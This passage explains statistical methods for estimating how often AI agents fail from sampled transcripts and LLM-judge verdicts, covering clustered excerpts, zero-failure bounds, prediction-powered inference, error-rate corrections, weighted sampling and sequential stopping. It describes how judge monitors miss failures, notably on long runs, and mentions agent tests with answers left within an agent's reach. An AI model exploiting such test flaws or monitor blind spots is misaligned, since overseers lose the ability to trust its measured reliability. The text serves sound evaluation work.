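Excerpts from the same transcript tend to resemble each other. An agent with a broken tool may struggle throughout a run, while another run goes smoothly. Ten excerpts from one run therefore provide less information about the failure rate than ten from different runs.

Survey statisticians measure this resemblance by a correlation ρ. It is 0 if excerpts from the same transcript are no more alike than excerpts from different ones, and 1 if they always get the same label. If a reviewer reads n excerpts, m from each transcript, they are worth about

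n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent excerpts. This is the formula that gave the number of independent judges in a panel. For 300 excerpts, ten from each of 30 transcripts, with ρ = 0.3, it gives 300/3.7, or about 81. Reading more of the same transcripts helps very little, since even 100 excerpts from each would be worth only 98.

Choosing one excerpt from each of 300 transcripts avoids correlation between excerpts from the same transcript, but the reviewer has to learn 300 tasks. Suppose learning each task takes 20 minutes and reviewing each excerpt takes another four. Ten excerpts from each of 30 transcripts then take 30 hours. In the same time, she could review three excerpts from each of 56 transcripts, which are as informative as about 105 independent excerpts. She could also review one excerpt from each of 75 transcripts, but that gives her only 75 independent excerpts. With these timings,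 three or four excerpts per transcript is the best choice.

Complete transcripts can also come in clusters, for example when many tasks use the same code repository. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. An analysis that treated the 400 tasks as independent found at least one false difference between the systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

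### When the sample contains no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent transcripts contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 transcripts without a failure, the limit is about 1%, just as it was for a detector's false alarms.

The formula assumes that readers never overlook a failure. If they notice each one with probability s, the limit is about 3/(sn). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of calculation to plan an audit of tests for AI agents, looking for flaws such as answers left where an agent could find them. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts if the reader catches every flaw, and 119 if the reader catches only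 half. The calculation also assumes that someone checks every reported flaw, so that no false alarms remain.

Someone who reads ten of a transcript's 200 steps will catch a single bad step 5% of the time. If she reads ten steps from each of 300 such transcripts and finds nothing wrong, up to 20% of the transcripts may still contain a bad step.

A sample without failures provides no estimate of ρ, the correlation between excerpts from the same transcript, so the developer can't safely assume that ten excerpts from each of 30 transcripts count as 81 independent excerpts. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each transcript once. This raises the upper limit on the share of bad excerpts to nearly 10%, from 1% if all 300 excerpts were independent.

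### Correcting a judge with human labels

An LLM judge can read every transcript in full, and people can check a sample of its verdicts. Suppose the developer has 10,000 transcripts. People label a random 300 of them and find 12 positives. The human labels alone give a failure rate of 12/300 = 4%, with a standard error of

√(0.04 · 0.96 / 300) = 0.0113

or 1.13 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 1.8% to 6.2%.

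Now a judge reads all 10,000 transcripts and flags 7.2% of them. For each transcript, let Y be the human label and F the judge's label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Since Y = F + (Y − F) for every transcript,

true failure rate = mean of F + mean of (Y − F)

The developer knows the first mean because the judge has labelled everything, and can estimate the second from the 300 transcripts that people labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general method, *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple average, it is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

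If the judge wrongly flags ten of the 300 transcripts and misses one failure, Y − F is −1 ten times, +1 once and 0 otherwise. Its mean is −9/300, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 7.2% − 3.0% = 4.2%. On average over random samples, the correction exactly cancels the judge's bias, however inaccurate the judge is.

The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two means:

√(variance of (Y − F)/n + variance of F/N)

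Here n = 300 and N = 10,000. (The formula treats the labelled transcripts as separate from the 10,000, which makes almost no difference here.) The variance of Y − F is 11/300 − 0.03² = 0.036, and the variance of F is 0.072 · 0.928 = 0.067. The standard error is 1.12 points, compared with 1.13 from human labels alone, so having the judge read 10,000 transcripts barely improves the estimate.

A second judge flags 4.5% of all transcripts. Among the 300 labelled transcripts, it wrongly flags two and misses one failure. The corrected rate is again 4.2%, but the standard error falls to 0.61 points. Without a judge, the developer would need about 1,000 human labels to get the same standard error. At an hour per transcript, this judge saves the developer about 700 hours of reading.

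When failures are rare, the variance of the human labels is close to the share of failures, and the variance of Y − F is close to the share of disagreements. A judge therefore improves this estimate only if it disagrees with people less often than failures occur. The first judge catches 11 of 12 failures and wrongly flags only 3.5% of clean transcripts, which would be respectable for many purposes, but its 11 disagreements are too close to the 12 failures for it to help here. If the failure rate were 0.5%, even the second judge's false flags would outnumber the failures.

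*PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean of Y in the sample + λ · (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. The λ that minimises the standard error can be calculated from the data. For the first judge it is about 0.5, because only 11 of the judge's 21 flags in the sample are correct and each flag should therefore count as about half a failure. The standard error then falls from 1.12 to 0.84 points, so the judge is worth using after all. However, this λ is a rough estimate because the sample contains only 12 failures.

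The intervals are only as reliable as the sample of human labels. If the developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with people on the same 300 transcripts, it will disagree with them less often there than on other transcripts, and the standard error will be too small. The final check therefore needs newly labelled transcripts. Even if the judge agrees with people on all 300 transcripts, it could still be wrong about 1% of the time, but the formula would set the uncertainty of the correction to zero.

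All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. If readers overlook a fifth of the failures, a true rate of 5% will look like 4%, and having the same readers label more transcripts won't fix the error.

### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes the labelled transcripts are not a random sample of the ones the developer wants to know about. For example, they may come from an earlier project, with failures added on purpose. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction can still work if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets.

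Let θ be the failure rate, r the judge's recall and a its false-positive rate. The judge flags bad transcripts that it catches and clean ones that it gets wrong, so the share of transcripts it flags is

q = rθ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for the failure rate gives

θ = (q − a) / (r − a)

For the first judge, r = 11/12, a = 10/288 and q = 0.072, which gives 4.2% again. Statisticians often write the denominator as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where sensitivity is recall and specificity is 1 − a.

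Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting this corrected rate instead of the judge's raw score, along with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Apart from small adjustments, the standard error is

√(q(1 − q)/N + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁) / (r − a)

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and bad transcripts with human labels. They simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. For most true accuracies, a 95% interval around its raw score almost never contained the true value, but the corrected interval did so about 95% of the time.

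When the human labels come from a random sample, prediction-powered inference is a better choice than correcting for the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that its variance is smaller in large samples. For the first judge in the example, the correction by error rates has a standard error of 1.27 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone.

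Lee and colleagues also worked out how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judged outputs. If the judge is equally accurate on positives and negatives, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%. By their formula, the minimum rises to about 97% when the true rate is 4%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

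The formula's main advantage is that the labelled set can have a different failure rate from the test set. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true accuracy in the test set at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the five estimates they compared, only the one from this formula remained unbiased. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a system's failure rate is below an agreed limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds the judge's two error rates into a statistical test that controls false rejections even in small samples.

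The correction can't be relied on if r and a differ between the labelled set and the runs being tested. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and catches 90% of failures in short runs but only 40% in long ones. A labelled set with equal numbers of short and long failures gives a recall of 65%. The developer then tests an agent that fails in 20% of its runs, always long ones. The judge flags 8% of the runs, so the corrected rate is 8%/0.65 = 12.3%, far below the true 20%.

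Real judges can perform this differently on short and long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not repeat, an earlier analysis of three judges that rated web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of the transcripts and 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues note that this doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

They then built a partly artificial test with four agents and gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates. The correction's estimates were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points on average, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that used a random sample of human labels for each agent were off by less than 0.3 points on average. The size of the correction's error depends on how they built the test, but random sampling works whatever causes the judge's mistakes.

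Because the formula divides by r − a, a judge that is barely better than chance greatly magnifies any error in r or a. If r − a is only 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes an error of 11 points in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a difference this small on real data, when Mistral Large judged two language models' answers to biology exam questions. The difference was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B.

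If a developer estimates the judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to correct the scores of two models, the comparison can rank the wrong model higher. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. That requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the expected saving.

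### Reading suspicious transcripts more often

If 4% of transcripts contain a failure, people who label 300 random transcripts spend most of their time on ones without failures. They can instead read more of the transcripts that the judge flags, as long as the developer then corrects the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling.

The first judge flagged 720 of the 10,000 transcripts. Suppose people read a random 150 of these and a random 150 of the other 9,280. Each flagged transcript in the sample then represents 720/150 = 4.8 transcripts, and each unflagged one represents 61.9. If people find 78 failures in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is

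(78 · 4.8 + 1 · 61.9) / 10,000 = 4.4%

Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 79/300, or 26%. More generally, if πᵢ is the probability of reading transcript i, the estimate is the sum of Yᵢ/πᵢ over the transcripts people read, divided by N. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952.

The table compares the methods for both judges, with 300 human labels in each case. It assumes the judges' error rates are those found in the original random sample.

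| Method | Standard error, first judge (10 false flags, 1 miss) | Standard error, second judge (2 false flags, 1 miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.13 points | 1.13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| The same with the best λ | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Correction by recall and false-positive rate | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| 150 flagged and 150 unflagged transcripts, reweighted | 0.56 | 0.51 |

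Weighted sampling makes the first judge almost as useful as the second, because people spend half of their reading on outputs it flags and can identify the false alarms. A judge that raises many false alarms but misses few failures can therefore be useful for choosing what people read, even if its verdicts add little to a random sample.

The estimate is most vulnerable to failures that the judge misses. A single failure among the 150 unflagged transcripts adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimate. At the error rates in the example, there is a 58% chance that these 150 contain no failures. If they contain none, the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.3 points, even though up to 2% of all unflagged transcripts could be failures, which would add 1.8 points to the overall rate. In that case, the developer should also report this 2% upper limit for the unflagged group.

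Anything that separates likely failures from unlikely ones can define the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the confidence a model reports in its answers. This confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the estimate relies only on random sampling within each group and the groups' known sizes.

The best number of transcripts to read from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For the first judge, this gives about 120 flagged and 180 unflagged transcripts, which is hardly better than an even split. Ameur and colleagues learned the allocation from a small pilot sample and set a minimum probability of reading each transcript so that no weight could become too large. In their test, the variance with uniform sampling was only 7.7% higher than with a perfect allocation. The gain is probably much larger when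 failures are rare and a judge finds most of them, as in the example.

Mohl and colleagues used weighted sampling to measure how well LLM judges found flaws in agent tests. They aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, then reweighted the results. GPT-5.4's estimated recall was 0.70 for flaws that left answers within the agent's reach, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.84. For broken tools, its estimated recall was 0.74, but the interval was wider, from 0.42 to 1.00, because few transcripts contained confirmed cases. The reviewers could see the judges' output, which may have made the labels agree more.

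When failures are rare, even a large sample of ordinary runs may not contain any. The developer can then run the system on inputs especially likely to make it fail, and weight each result by how common its input is in ordinary use relative to the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes some ordinary inputs into the test to limit these weights. If a tenth of the inputs come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10.

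Weighted estimates only work if the test includes the kinds of failure that matter. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared them with direct counts of failures. The weighted estimates were usually far too low when the sample had missed most of the failures that occur in ordinary use. They were far too high when a rare failure turned up once, because that single case had a very large weight. A developer can't tell from the sample alone which failures it has missed.

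### Stopping when the interval looks good

The calculations so far assume that the developer decides in advance how many transcripts people will read. If the developer instead recalculates the interval after each batch and stops once it looks narrow or reassuring, each recalculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. Stopping at a reassuring result also makes the developer more likely to stop at one of these misses.

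Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 runs and recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run. Only 53.5% of the series had intervals that all contained the true rate. They also tested a confidence sequence, which uses wider intervals designed to all contain the true rate with 95% probability. These intervals all contained it in 99.5% of the series. The guarantee requires that the agent stays the same and that its tasks are independent, so it doesn't cover an agent that the developer updates between runs.

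A better method can recover some of the lost precision. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates how many headlines in a collection contain misinformation, using three LLM judges and selected human labels. Its method needed 616 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method. The true share was 55%. At that share, a fixed random sample of about 380 human labels gives an ordinary interval of the same width without any LLM judges. A developer who needs one estimate before a release would therefore save labels by fixing the sample size in advance. Accepting the wider intervals makes more sense for continuous monitoring, where people check the results every week and may have to act on any of them.
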